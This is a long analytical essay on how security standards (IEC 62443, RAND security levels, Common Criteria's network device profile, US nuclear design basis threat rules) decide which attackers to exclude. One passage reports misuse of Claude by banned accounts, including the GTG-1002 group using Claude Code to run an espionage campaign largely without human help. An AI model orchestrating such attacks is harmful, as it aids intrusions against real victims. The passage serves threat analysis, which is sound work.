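IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), part of the IEC 62443 standard, sets four security levels, SL1 to SL4, for the control systems in factories, power stations and similar plants. As Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises them, SL1 covers accidental or casual violations, and SL2 covers an isolated hacker with general skills and low motivation. SL3 covers groups such as hacktivists and terrorists, with moderate motivation and skills specific to industrial systems. SL4 covers nation states with extended resources and high motivation.

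IEC and RAND use the same abbreviations for different levels, which can cause confusion. IEC's SL4 is its top level and covers nation states in general, while RAND's SL4 leaves nation states' highest-priority operations to SL5. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a guide for industrial firms, objects to ranking by attacker because it makes a cyber risk hard to compare with the other risks a company could spend money on. According to PERA, many companies rank systems by the consequences of a failure instead. That helps with budgeting, but a reviewer can't tell from consequences alone which attackers the system can withstand.

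### One scale for several kinds of attacker

All of these schemes rank attackers on a single scale, although skill, access, money and motive can vary separately. In Schneider Electric's summary of IEC 62443, skills, motivation, means and resources generally rise together from level to level, and the summary does not list access. A dismissed maintenance engineer might know the plant's control system well, badly want revenge and have almost no money. His motivation belongs at SL4, his skills at SL3 or SL4, and his resources at SL2. A designer who assigns him to SL2 will underestimate him, but assigning him to SL4 means paying for defences against a nation state.

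Common Criteria leaves motivation out of the points on the grounds that it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack, except at the extremes, and that the value of an asset is subjective. Motivation influences how much skill and money an attacker will commit, so a writer should consider it when choosing a level. This is reasonable, but a score therefore doesn't show whether many people want to carry out an attack or nobody would bother.

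Two attacks can also score the same when the attackers differ in access. Suppose a former designer of the door controller attacks it with a secret that only a few of the manufacturer's staff know (11 points). He is proficient (3), needs ten days to prepare (2), connects for an afternoon (1) and uses standard equipment (0). His attack scores 17, the same as the expert burglar's. He already has the secret that accounts for 11 of those points, but the score measures how hard it would be for a stranger to obtain what the attack requires. At VAN.3, evaluators would classify both attacks as residual vulnerabilities, and a buyer could not tell from the word "Moderate" that one of the excluded attackers used to work for the manufacturer.

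Common Criteria does let the writer of a security target avoid this problem by stating the assumed level of each factor instead of naming a band. For example, the writer may state that attackers are experts with specialised equipment. A writer could then assume attackers with critical knowledge and very little time, and a reviewer could dispute either assumption.

RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by placing its categories on a "single scale", on which each category includes the capacities of all those below it. Insiders do not fit this scale, because a disgruntled researcher may have less hacking skill than an OC2 professional but have access to the weights that the professional lacks. RAND puts insiders in OC3 based on the investment needed to defend against them rather than their ability. That investment is about the same as for a criminal syndicate, although the measures only partly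 overlap.

This causes little harm to a company buying defences, because the SL3 list combines the measures needed against both groups. RAND also scores each attack method by the OC3 member best at it, so the attacker in its table has both the syndicate's tools and the employee's access. Real insiders will usually be weaker than that, unless a syndicate recruits one.

The scale can mislead readers when a company uses it to describe the attackers it has excluded. SL2 omits insiders, whom RAND considers among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND states this in a note after the list of SL2 measures, while the definition mentions only professional opportunistic efforts. A reader who sees "SL2" could easily assume the excluded attackers are large criminal gangs and forget that they include staff. A single tier number also cannot express distinctions among insiders, such as the one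 Anthropic's policy makes when it excludes sophisticated insiders.

### When AI supplies the skill

Common Criteria notes that its factors can substitute for one another; expertise or equipment, for example, can replace time. It also notes that an attacker needs little expertise once someone else has built a tool and distributed it freely. AI models make both substitutions easier.

Suppose the burglar is only proficient (3), and an AI agent helps her find the flaw and write the program in five days (1). The manual still adds 3 points and the afternoon's connection adds 1. If the agent is a public model, it seems to fit the definition of standard equipment (0), so the attack scores 8. The same controller could meet VAN.3 when the attack scored 17, but now it fails at every level.

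The score is higher if only a restricted model can do the work. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose not to release publicly in April 2026 after the model had found thousands of flaws by itself. Bespoke equipment includes very sophisticated software and tools with controlled distribution, so a burglar who needed such a model would score 7 more points, or 15 in total, and the controller could still meet VAN.3. The controller's rating would then depend on when another company decided to release a model. O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic for his group under the time needed to find a vulnerability, so certification specialists are at least considering the problem.

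*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI changes the ranking of attackers. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein extracted the techniques that each user had asked Claude to help with from a summary of the account's activity, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations.

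They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition because multiplication would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

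Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice, then found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remainder, so skill explained about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

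Guru and colleagues conclude that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning the use of software that lets a model link and carry out the stages of an attack itself. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran much of the operation without human help.

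In that conclusion, the finding about skill comes from all 832 accounts, while the claim about orchestration rests largely on GTG-1002. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the sample. They could count lateral movement, but it is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so part of the ten-point gap may come from the scoring itself. They made a correction for skill but report no similar one for lateral movement.

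The sample is also limited because Guru and colleagues chose only banned accounts with records detailed enough to classify. Everyone in it used Anthropic's products and got caught, so it omits skilled attackers who avoided detection or didn't need AI. Their absence could make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. Anthropic also designed the score and applied it to its own users. The study is good evidence that, among people caught misusing Claude, skill is a weak indicator of how worrying the misuse is, but it does not show that orchestration predicts damage.

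Other observers expect the same trend. Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that agents let attackers expand their operations cheaply and work faster than human defenders can respond. Nevo, who led the RAND report that defined the five categories, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

RAND's definitions can accommodate this change better than its examples can. An OC3 operation is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months, so a hobbyist with $1,000 belongs in OC3 if his agents do that much work. RAND states that the definitions take precedence over the titles. But a company that chose SL1 because only hobbyists were likely to attack it would now be relying on an outdated belief about what hobbyists can do. Labels for people, such as "expert" or the "novice"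 in the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case, go out of date in the same way unless the writer states which AI tools the person is assumed to have.

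## The network device profile and the committee that chose its attackers

SAIC could add nine threats of its own to the Windows 2000 security target because NSA's profile listed none. If every router maker did the same, buyers would struggle to compare the certificates. Common Criteria now addresses this with the collaborative protection profile, a single statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for one class of products. An international technical community of vendors, testing laboratories and government schemes writes each profile.

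### From ten governments to one text

Governments started work on the profile for network devices, such as routers, switches and firewalls. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), on which national schemes cooperate, set up a working group. Common Criteria's *Network Fundamentals and Firewalls* lists participants from ten countries, including Australia, India, Japan, the UK and the US. In May 2014 the group issued the CCDB's *Network Device Fundamentals Essential Security Requirements*, a three-page draft containing material from the UK.

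The draft describes a powerful attacker who can send any packets to the device and can intercept, alter or drop traffic on its way there. He has many sample devices to practise on and an "arbitrary amount of time" to study the traffic. CCDB also assumed that the device has no general-purpose computing functions and that its surroundings protect it from physical attack. It left virtual devices, virus scanning and intrusion detection out of scope. It separately listed two capabilities that later editions might require: built-in two-factor authentication and internal features that make the device more resilient to a breach.

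CCDB then invited people by letter to form the community that would write the profile. That community, the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), has members from certification bodies, laboratories and vendors. Anyone can ask to join by email. ND iTC published its first draft for public review in September 2014 and its first finished edition in February 2015. The current edition, version 4.0, is ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025).

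National schemes decide separately whether to endorse the text, so endorsement isn't automatic. In January 2026 the Canadian Common Criteria Program (2026) endorsed version 4.0 and stated that it considers the security problem definition appropriate for the intended uses. A public body's support for that definition matters because Common Criteria treats it as axiomatic. A Common Criteria status sheet from November 2020 lists only the US as having endorsed the network device profile, although four countries had endorsed the related firewall document.

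### Eight threats and the strength of the attacker

| Threat | Main defence the profile requires |
|---|---|
| An intruder gains administrator access, for example by impersonating an administrator or replaying a session | Authenticating administrators, and locking or ending idle sessions |
| An attacker breaks weak encryption or guesses a short key | Specified algorithms and methods of generating keys |
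| An attacker exploits a badly designed protocol to read or change critical traffic | Standard secure protocols |
| An attacker exploits weak authentication between two machines, such as a guessable shared password | Protocols that authenticate the machines at each end |
| Someone supplies a compromised software update | Cryptographic checks on updates |
| Someone changes the device's security functions without the administrator noticing | Activity records, sent securely to another machine |
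| An attacker steals or replaces passwords and keys | Secure storage and destruction of keys |
| An outsider takes advantage of a security function that has failed | Self-tests |

These threats include an attacker on an outside network, whom the Windows 2000 documents excluded. ND iTC states that traffic may pass through untrusted systems and that the device must protect its own critical communications from those systems.

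But the threat descriptions contain nothing about the attacker's skill, money or time. ND iTC mostly calls him a "threat agent" and leaves out CCDB's references to arbitrary time and sample devices. The main indication of his strength is the level of vulnerability analysis the profile requires, VAN.1, which is the lowest of the five.

On Common Criteria's general scoring table, a VAN.1 product fails only if a successful attack scores 9 points or fewer. An expert (6 points) might spend a month (4 points) finding a flaw in a router, using public information, an ordinary laptop and access over the Internet, which add no points. Her attack scores 10, so the router could still pass. An attack that took more than six months would score 19 for time alone. CCDB's attacker could therefore defeat a certified device by exploiting what evaluators would classify as a residual vulnerability.

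The two descriptions may be consistent. A device can use encryption that would withstand decades of traffic analysis even if its evaluators searched only modestly for programming errors. But a buyer who reads the threat about administrator access could easily conclude that the certificate also covers expert attackers. The buyer would have to notice the abbreviation for the vulnerability level and look up the scoring table in another document to learn that it doesn't.

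### Twelve assumptions and the people who inherit them

ND iTC introduces its assumptions by explaining that the device is not expected to provide assurance in any of these areas, so the profile contains no requirements against the associated threats. This makes each assumption a declared exclusion. Seven apply to all devices, and an eighth applies to those made of several components:

| Assumption | What the profile excludes | Who has to deal with it |
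|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Anyone who can get at the device itself | Whoever secures the site |
| Limited functionality | Unrelated software that administrators install or run | Administrators |
| No protection of passing traffic | Attacks on data that only crosses the device | Other security measures on the network |
| Trusted administrators | A malicious administrator | The organisation that appoints them |
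| Regular updates | Attacks through flaws that an available update would fix | Administrators |
| Secure administrator credentials | Theft of an administrator's private key from another computer | Whoever protects that computer |
| No residual information | Recovery of keys from discarded equipment | Administrators |
| Components running | An undetected attack on, or failure of, one component | Administrators |

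The other four assumptions apply only to virtual devices, which are programs that do the job of a router or firewall inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others). ND iTC assumes that the people running the virtualisation software are trustworthy and keep it updated, that the software isolates the virtual machines from one another, and that it is configured correctly.

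These assumptions are far easier to use than the ones for Windows 2000. ND iTC states that it does not expect the product to withstand physical access or a malicious administrator. After each assumption, it names the objective the customer's environment must meet, and some objectives include practical instructions. For example, the administrator of a virtual device should remove unnecessary virtual hardware and turn off unused communication between virtual machines. The corresponding objective for Windows 2000 only required people to install and manage the system securely.

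The assumption about updates is weaker. ND iTC expects administrators to install them "on a regular basis" but gives no interval, so a customer who updates once a year could claim to comply. The assumption also depends on the vendor releasing updates, but the assurance requirements for flaw remediation, which cover how a vendor handles reported flaws, are in an optional annex. A vendor can therefore meet the profile without anyone evaluating how it fixes flaws.

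Some attackers, including those who attempt denial of service, appear in neither the eight threats nor the twelve assumptions. In 2014 CCDB required devices to be robust against malformed packets and denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a device. In its introduction, CCDB promised some protection against common network attacks, "such as Denial-of-service attacks". The introduction to version 4.0 repeats that sentence almost word for word but drops the quoted phrase. Evaluators might still find such a weakness, but a reader cannot tell whether ND iTC meant to exclude the attacker. The lists also omit anyone who tampers with a device before delivery, whereas NSA's 1999 profile warned readers that it did not fully address malicious developers.

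### What exact conformance forbids

A security target that claims this profile must show exact conformance. It has to include every mandatory requirement, and its writer can add others only from the profile's lists of optional and selection-based requirements, not from elsewhere in the Common Criteria catalogues. The writer can't change the threats, assumptions or environment objectives, except to leave out parts that apply only to distributed or virtual devices when the product is neither.

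This prevents a vendor from dropping the check on software updates or assuming that every connected machine is friendly. It also prevents a vendor from claiming more than the profile requires. Suppose a manufacturer builds a router for street cabinets, with a case that erases the router's keys when someone opens it. The profile excludes physical attack, and ND iTC states that evaluators will assess no additional functionality, so the certificate cannot cover this protection. The ban on additions also applies to assurance requirements, so the manufacturer can't claim the deeper search of VAN.3.

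The most surprising exclusion is the traffic that passes through a device, because handling that traffic is what a router or firewall is for. The ND iTC says it aims for a compliant device to "behave well" on the network and do no harm. A certificate for a firewall evaluated against the base profile alone shows that administrators can manage the firewall securely, but not that it blocks hostile traffic.

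Vendors can fill this gap with modules, add-on documents for particular kinds of device. Each module can add its own threats, assumptions and requirements, and ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* (2026) shows which modules vendors may combine with the profile. On 30 March 2026, it listed two for version 4.0, one for firewalls and one for LiFi (wireless networking by light). It listed eleven for the previous version, including modules for intrusion prevention and for VPN gateways, which carry private traffic over public networks, so vendors who wanted an evaluation under the VPN gateway module at that date had to use the older profile. ND iTC adds that listing a module does not mean endorsing it.

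The set of modules is still growing. In April 2026 the US scheme published NIAP's *PP-Module for Software-Defined Networking Controllers* (2026), which covers programs that centrally direct a network's traffic. A module is the usual way to bring an excluded attacker back into scope, but someone has to write one for a whole class of products, so the manufacturer of one unusually strong router can't bring the attacker back through its own security target.

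### How the committee changed an assumption

The assumption of limited functionality shows how scope can change between editions. In 2014, CCDB assumed that network devices had no compilers, debugging tools, web servers or user applications, unless these directly supported security. This assumption was about the device, so a reviewer could have disproved it by finding a compiler. In version 4.0, ND iTC instead assumes that administrators will not use the device as a general-purpose computer by installing or running outside software, even if it has an interface that would let them.

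A router that comes with a scripting language unrelated to security contradicts the assumption as worded in 2014. Under the 2025 wording, the router is acceptable as long as administrators don't use the language, which shifts the duty from the manufacturer to the customer. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account has no reason to respect that duty and can use the language.

The change is well justified because the older wording was a claim about the product, and Common Criteria allows assumptions only about the environment. But ND iTC did not change the matching objective to fit, so the objective still requires that no general-purpose computing capabilities be available on the device, apart from services needed to operate, administer and support it. A customer can meet the assumption by giving administrators clear instructions, but has no obvious way to meet the objective if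 the manufacturer built in the scripting language.

ND iTC left little explanation of the change. The revision history describes version 4.0 only as "Released for use". The preceding edition, ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023), uses the same names for its assumptions, so a reader comparing the contents pages would not see any rewording. Headings can also make a change look bigger than it is. ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2015) listed password cracking as a separate threat. The current edition does not, but it mentions weak administrator passwords under another threat and requires devices with remote password logins to respond to repeated failures.

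ND iTC has also widened the scope by admitting the virtual devices that CCDB excluded. Vendors can have these devices evaluated in two ways. Suppose an attacker rents a virtual machine on the same physical computer as a virtual firewall and tries to break into the firewall from there. In the first option, the virtualisation software is part of the environment, so ND iTC assumes that it will keep the attacker out. In the second, the virtualisation software is part of the evaluated product and has to meet the relevant requirements, and the computer may not host unrelated virtual machines. A buyer who sees only that the firewall conforms to the profile would not know which option the vendor chose.

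### Who can object, and what record remains

Between editions, people can send ND iTC a request for interpretation, and ND iTC may answer with a technical decision that clarifies or amends the text. ND iTC's *Network Device Technical Decisions* lists 20 published between April 2024 and March 2025. Laboratories and national schemes both raise issues. A testing laboratory's observation about the lifetimes of encrypted connections led to ND iTC's *Applying TD0800 to NDcPP v3.0E* (2024). ND iTC's *Clarification of audit selections in FMT_SMF.1.1* (2024) deals with a repeated option and carries a NIAP issue number.

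Each decision is much better documented than the rewritten assumption was. ND iTC records it on a standard public form that gives the date, the issue, the affected sections, any earlier interpretation it replaces and the end of a transition period. The form also shows whether the whole community or its interpretations team approved the decision.

However, people have used this process almost entirely to contest requirements and tests. None of the 20 entries lists a threat or an assumption as the affected part, although two list only "multiple". One of those two, from July 2024, expanded the scope of the firewall module, so ND iTC can alter scope in this way. According to HCD iTC's *Hardcopy Devices Technical Decisions*, a reviewer successfully challenged the threat definitions of the community responsible for printers and similar machines, which issued a decision in February 2024 because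 some of the definitions did not meet the Common Criteria rules.

That challenge concerned the form of the threats, which the standard regulates. Someone who thinks that routers in street cabinets face physical tampering by thieves has a harder task, because the profile clearly excludes that threat and leaves nothing to interpret. This critic can argue for a change in the next edition by writing to ND iTC, commenting on a public draft or joining the community. According to *General Decision Making*, guidance from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), technical communities should decide by consensus and vote only if that fails. The critic could also try to persuade a national scheme to withhold its endorsement.

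Another technical community, DSC-iTC, keeps a fuller record of such arguments. Under its *public review process*, reviewers can comment on GitHub or by spreadsheet, and DSC-iTC adds the spreadsheet comments to GitHub and answers all comments there. It asks anyone who wants a change to propose specific wording. A similar record for the limited-functionality assumption would let readers see who wanted the change and whether anyone had objected.

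### Whether vendors weakened the attacker

Vendors take part in the committee's drafting, which raises the suspicion that they will agree on an attacker whom their products can already withstand. ND iTC published its *Clarification on FIA_AFL.1 Application Note 118 regarding reboot-based lockout recovery* (2025) with "Cisco Confidential", the marking of a large maker of network equipment, still at the top. *Other authentication mechanisms in FIA_UIA_EXT.1.3* (2025), also from ND iTC, has a bilingual government marking in the same place. These markings suggest that Cisco and a government body handled the files, but they do not show who made the decisions.

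The history only partly supports the suspicion. Governments wrote the first description of the attacker and made it demanding, but they were also the first to assume that the environment would take care of physical attacks. The choice of VAN.1 and the disappearance of denial of service from the text would both suit vendors, but they might equally suit laboratories that need repeatable tests or governments that want many products to choose from. Without a record of the discussions, an outsider cannot tell which of these interests, if any, led to the changes.

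The benefits of a negotiated scope are easier to show. A buyer can read one free document and know the threats and assumptions for every router certified against it. ND iTC's *ND Supporting Document* (2025) prescribes how evaluators check each requirement, which makes results from different laboratories more comparable. For a buyer who needs a dependable minimum, the negotiated scope is a clear improvement on the Windows 2000 arrangement, in which the company that wrote the security target also evaluated the product.

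Exact conformance serves buyers who face stronger attackers less well, because two routers with very different defences can receive the same certificate. Such buyers have to investigate the difference themselves, as NSA does for products that protect classified information. According to NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a vendor must have NIAP certification and must also sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities. NSA then considers the vendor's past willingness to fix flaws, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or influence. These checks address two gaps in the profile, which makes its flaw remediation requirements optional and does not cover tampering before delivery. A hospital or a small internet provider that buys the same router faces the same gaps, but usually has much less power to make a vendor sign such an agreement.

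## US nuclear plants and the attacks left to the state

US nuclear regulation leaves defense against some excluded attackers to the federal government, including armed forces that neither the plant nor its regulator can command. Under the network device profile, whoever buys the router is responsible for handling most of the excluded attackers.

The companies that run US nuclear power plants defend them with private guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses these companies and sets the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. This description appears in *Purpose and scope*, the opening section of the physical protection rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. A separate NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts the companies from defending against the country's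 enemies.

### One rule about abilities, another about identity

For sabotage, the design basis threat describes trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They can attack as one group, as several groups or as individuals using separate entrances. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. An insider may give them information, turn off alarms or join the fighting. The plant must also withstand car bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. This description is much more detailed than the network device profile's "threat agent", but it doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

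Under the enemies rule, a company applying for a licence need not take measures specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person.

If a hostile government sends six commandos with rifles and explosives, the company does not have to take special measures against them. But the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice announcing and explaining a major revision, states that the design basis threat does not depend on the attackers' identity, sponsor or nationality. If six terrorists with the same training and weapons would fall within it, the guards must already be able to stop the commandos. The NRC calls any stronger force "beyond-DBT", whoever sent it. A plant can therefore exclude attackers either because of who they are or because of what they can do.

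### A Miami resident and the fear of Cuba

The enemies rule dates from a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) recounts it. Florida Power & Light applied to build the reactors in 1966, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, arranged a hearing. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He argued that the Commission should consider the likelihood of an attack throughout the reactors' expected working life, from 1970 to 2011, and not just in 1967.

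The hearing board admitted Siegel and asked the Commission whether enemy attack was a proper subject. The Commission told the board not to consider it. On 9 February 1967, the day before the board heard arguments about admitting Siegel, the Commission had approved a proposed rule excluding the subject. When Siegel tried to question witnesses about protection against attack, the board stopped him. The Commission adopted the rule in September after inviting written comments. It refused Siegel a formal public hearing but offered him a meeting with an official, which he did not take up.

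The Commission argued that a civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon. It also argued that, by tradition, the military dealt with such attacks and all citizens shared the burden, and that the relevant information was largely secret and unsuitable for a public hearing. It did not base the exclusion on an attack being unlikely. The Commission added that a reactor's massive containment and rapid shutdown systems, though designed for accidents, might help in an attack.

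The court upheld the rule in August 1968. It found that Congress had given the Commission unusually broad discretion and that nothing in the law required the Commission to consider enemy attack. The court read "the common defense and security" as referring to matters such as keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands, and public health and safety as referring to industrial accidents. An applicant therefore had to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984.

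The judges decided that the Commission had the power to exclude the threat. They did not examine whether the armed forces could protect Turkey Point. Their ruling also made the exclusion very hard to contest in a licensing case, because Siegel had no right to question witnesses on a subject that the Commission could treat as irrelevant.

People living near the plants still bore some of the risk. In 1957 Congress had set up private insurance and government indemnities for people injured in reactor incidents, but it excluded claims arising from an act of war.

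### How industry comments affected the list

The NRC wrote its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added vehicle bombs after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a larger vehicle bomb. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the NRC chose these new requirements.

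NRC analysts began with intelligence about terrorist attacks worldwide. They first removed abilities that a foreign military was more likely to have than a terrorist group, so the distinction behind the 1967 rule shaped the list. For each remaining ability, they considered who had used it, where, how often and against what kind of target. In January 2003 they sent a draft to other agencies, state governments and the industry, whose trade body is the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The five-member commission that heads the NRC then voted on the analysts' final recommendations.

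| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely, easy for police to notice, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a distance | Reduce it to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Remove several | Removed two more |
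| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Keep | Kept, but accepted that screening and monitoring staff makes one less likely |

NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds after further study of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. GAO replied that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process created an appearance of industry influence, but did not find that the industry had dictated the list, and the analysts did reject the objection about insiders. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that GAO had documented "inappropriate influence".

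The commissioners' removal of two weapons is the clearest sign that intelligence alone did not determine the list. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States. The other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. One commissioner wrote that they were typical of an enemy of the United States, thereby applying a rule about who the attackers are to the weapons they carry. Another agreed that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. The Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites against sabotage and works from similar intelligence, included weapons that the NRC left out.

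GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards. It asked the commissioners to write down the factors they use and how they weigh them, so that others could follow the decision. It also asked the NRC to have a different office collect the industry's comments. The NRC objected that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners already explained their reasons in their votes.

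GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. The NRC did change who handles comments. GAO's evidence for the criteria was the NRC's 2007 rule, in which the NRC again rejected detailed criteria as "unduly restrictive". The rule lists considerations such as threat assessments and the legal limits on guards' weapons but doesn't explain how to weigh them, so a reviewer would still struggle to show that the commissioners had applied their own test wrongly.

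### The argument over aircraft

The NRC made the 2003 changes by order, without first publishing a proposed rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the California community group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued over this. The case ended when the NRC agreed to make a rule in the normal way, which gave the public a text to comment on.

By then another group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned the NRC to require defences against attackers as capable as those of September 2001. It wanted each plant to have a "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables far enough from the reactor to stop an airliner before it hit. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider twelve factors in its revision, including threats from the air. About 820 of the 919 comments the NRC received supported beamhenges or similar barriers.

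The NRC left aircraft out of the rule it published in March 2007. It reasoned that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, which private guards cannot have. Someone would also need time to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire, and firing could harm people nearby. The NRC assigned active defence to other parts of government, such as the military commands responsible for North America and the agencies that oversee aviation.

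These reasons do not apply to a steel shield, which needs neither missiles nor permission to fire. The NRC rejected the shields because it believed its existing orders were enough. Since 2002 it had required plants to plan for losing large areas to fire or explosion, so the companies remained responsible for limiting the damage from a crash. NRC engineers had also studied a limited number of plants and found it unlikely that an airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. A reviewer would need the studies to test this claim about consequences, but the NRC published only a summary.

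Some commenters suspected that cost was the real reason for the limits on the threat. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not done so in the 2007 rulemaking. But the 2007 rule largely made the 2003 requirements permanent, and GAO reported that in 2003 the NRC had asked the industry what defences would cost. One commissioner had supported including a weapon partly because he thought plants could afford to defend against it. The NRC's denial therefore does not rule out that cost affected the 2003 requirements.

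In the Ninth Circuit case *Public Citizen v. NRC*, Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the NRC's omission of aircraft. They argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily and unlawfully, which is harder to prove than that a longer list of threats would make plants safer. ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) reports that the court rejected the challenge in July 2009. Congress had told the NRC to "consider" attacks from the air but had not required it to include them. Courthouse News quotes the judges' distinction between "adequate protection" and "absolute protection". Judge Thomas dissented in part.

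The same court had ruled against the NRC three years earlier. According to JURIST's *Appeals court rules nuclear plant expansion must be weighed for terror risk* (2006), the NRC had left terrorism out of its environmental assessment of a project at California's Diablo Canyon plant, calling an attack "remote and highly speculative". The judges found this inconsistent with the NRC's own plans to review security. No comparable fact could refute the exclusion of aircraft, which rested mainly on a judgement about what private guards should have to do rather than on a prediction. The earlier ruling also required the NRC only to examine the risk of terrorism, not to defend against it.

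### What the public can read

The published rule is an outline. The NRC keeps the specific weapons and other details in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified or "safeguards" information, a protected category for security details. Only people with clearance and a need to know may see them. While the 2007 rule was open for comment, the NRC shared drafts of these documents with plant operators, NEI and the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but refused to share them with the public.

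The NRC argued that the public could comment without the protected details, and pointed out that people had suggested numbers of attackers and amounts of explosive. But these commenters could not know whether the protected figures were already higher. Several asked the NRC to assume an attacking force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 2001. The NRC answered that one official report treated the attacks as four separate hijackings, but conceded that the FBI had counted them as one act by four coordinated teams. It said it had chosen the size of the force after a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, but did not give the result.

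The 2007 revision also made the outline less definite. The old text described weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons, which set a ceiling. The new text says only "including", so automatic weapons are now an example. The NRC also removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group", which it considered too subjective. These changes let the agency respond to new intelligence without rewriting the rule, but the public now knows less about which ground attackers it has excluded. The NRC openly excludes attacks by aircraft, much as GSA's Class 6 label excludes forced entry, but it keeps the limit for attacks on foot secret.

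The industry also disliked the arrangement and wanted the NRC to make the protected documents part of the rule, so that the agency could not change them without consultation. The NRC declined, describing the documents as guidance with no legal force, but agreed to write an evaluation whenever a changed threat required changing them. The details matter because the NRC tests plants with mock attacks that use the specified numbers of attackers, weapons and tactics.

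Despite the secrecy, outside reviewers from GAO read the protected material, wrote a classified report for Congress and published a version without the sensitive details. Because of that review, the public knows that two weapons were removed, but not which ones.

### Whether the state has taken on the job

The enemies rule relieves companies of a duty without assigning it to anyone else. The Atomic Energy Commission named the "defense establishment" and the internal security agencies only in the notice explaining the rule, and it had no power to give them orders. Its successor, the NRC, also lacks that power. In 2007 the NRC wrote that it could not demand troops or put federal guards in charge of plants, and that Congress had not required either measure.

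Several commenters asked for a clear line between the company's responsibilities and the government's. The NRC considered such a line neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted every available force to respond to an attack. It expects guards facing a stronger enemy than the design basis threat to keep fighting, though with gradually less effect. Having no line makes sense during an attack, when nobody should hold back because a task is someone else's responsibility. But it makes planning harder to check, because a reviewer cannot compare what the government has promised with what the plant lacks.

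The NRC and GAO described several checks on the two halves of the defence as of 2006 and 2007:

| Check | Who took part | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Mock attacks, planned for each site every three years | Plant guards, mock attackers and NRC inspectors | The response of police and other outside agencies, which plants only pretended to call |
| Reviews of security "outside the fence" | The Department of Homeland Security, with agencies such as the FBI and the NRC | Security inside the fence, which the department left to the NRC |
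| A tabletop exercise about an aircraft attack, March 2006 | The NRC, Homeland Security, the FBI and the military | Whether aircraft or troops would arrive in time |

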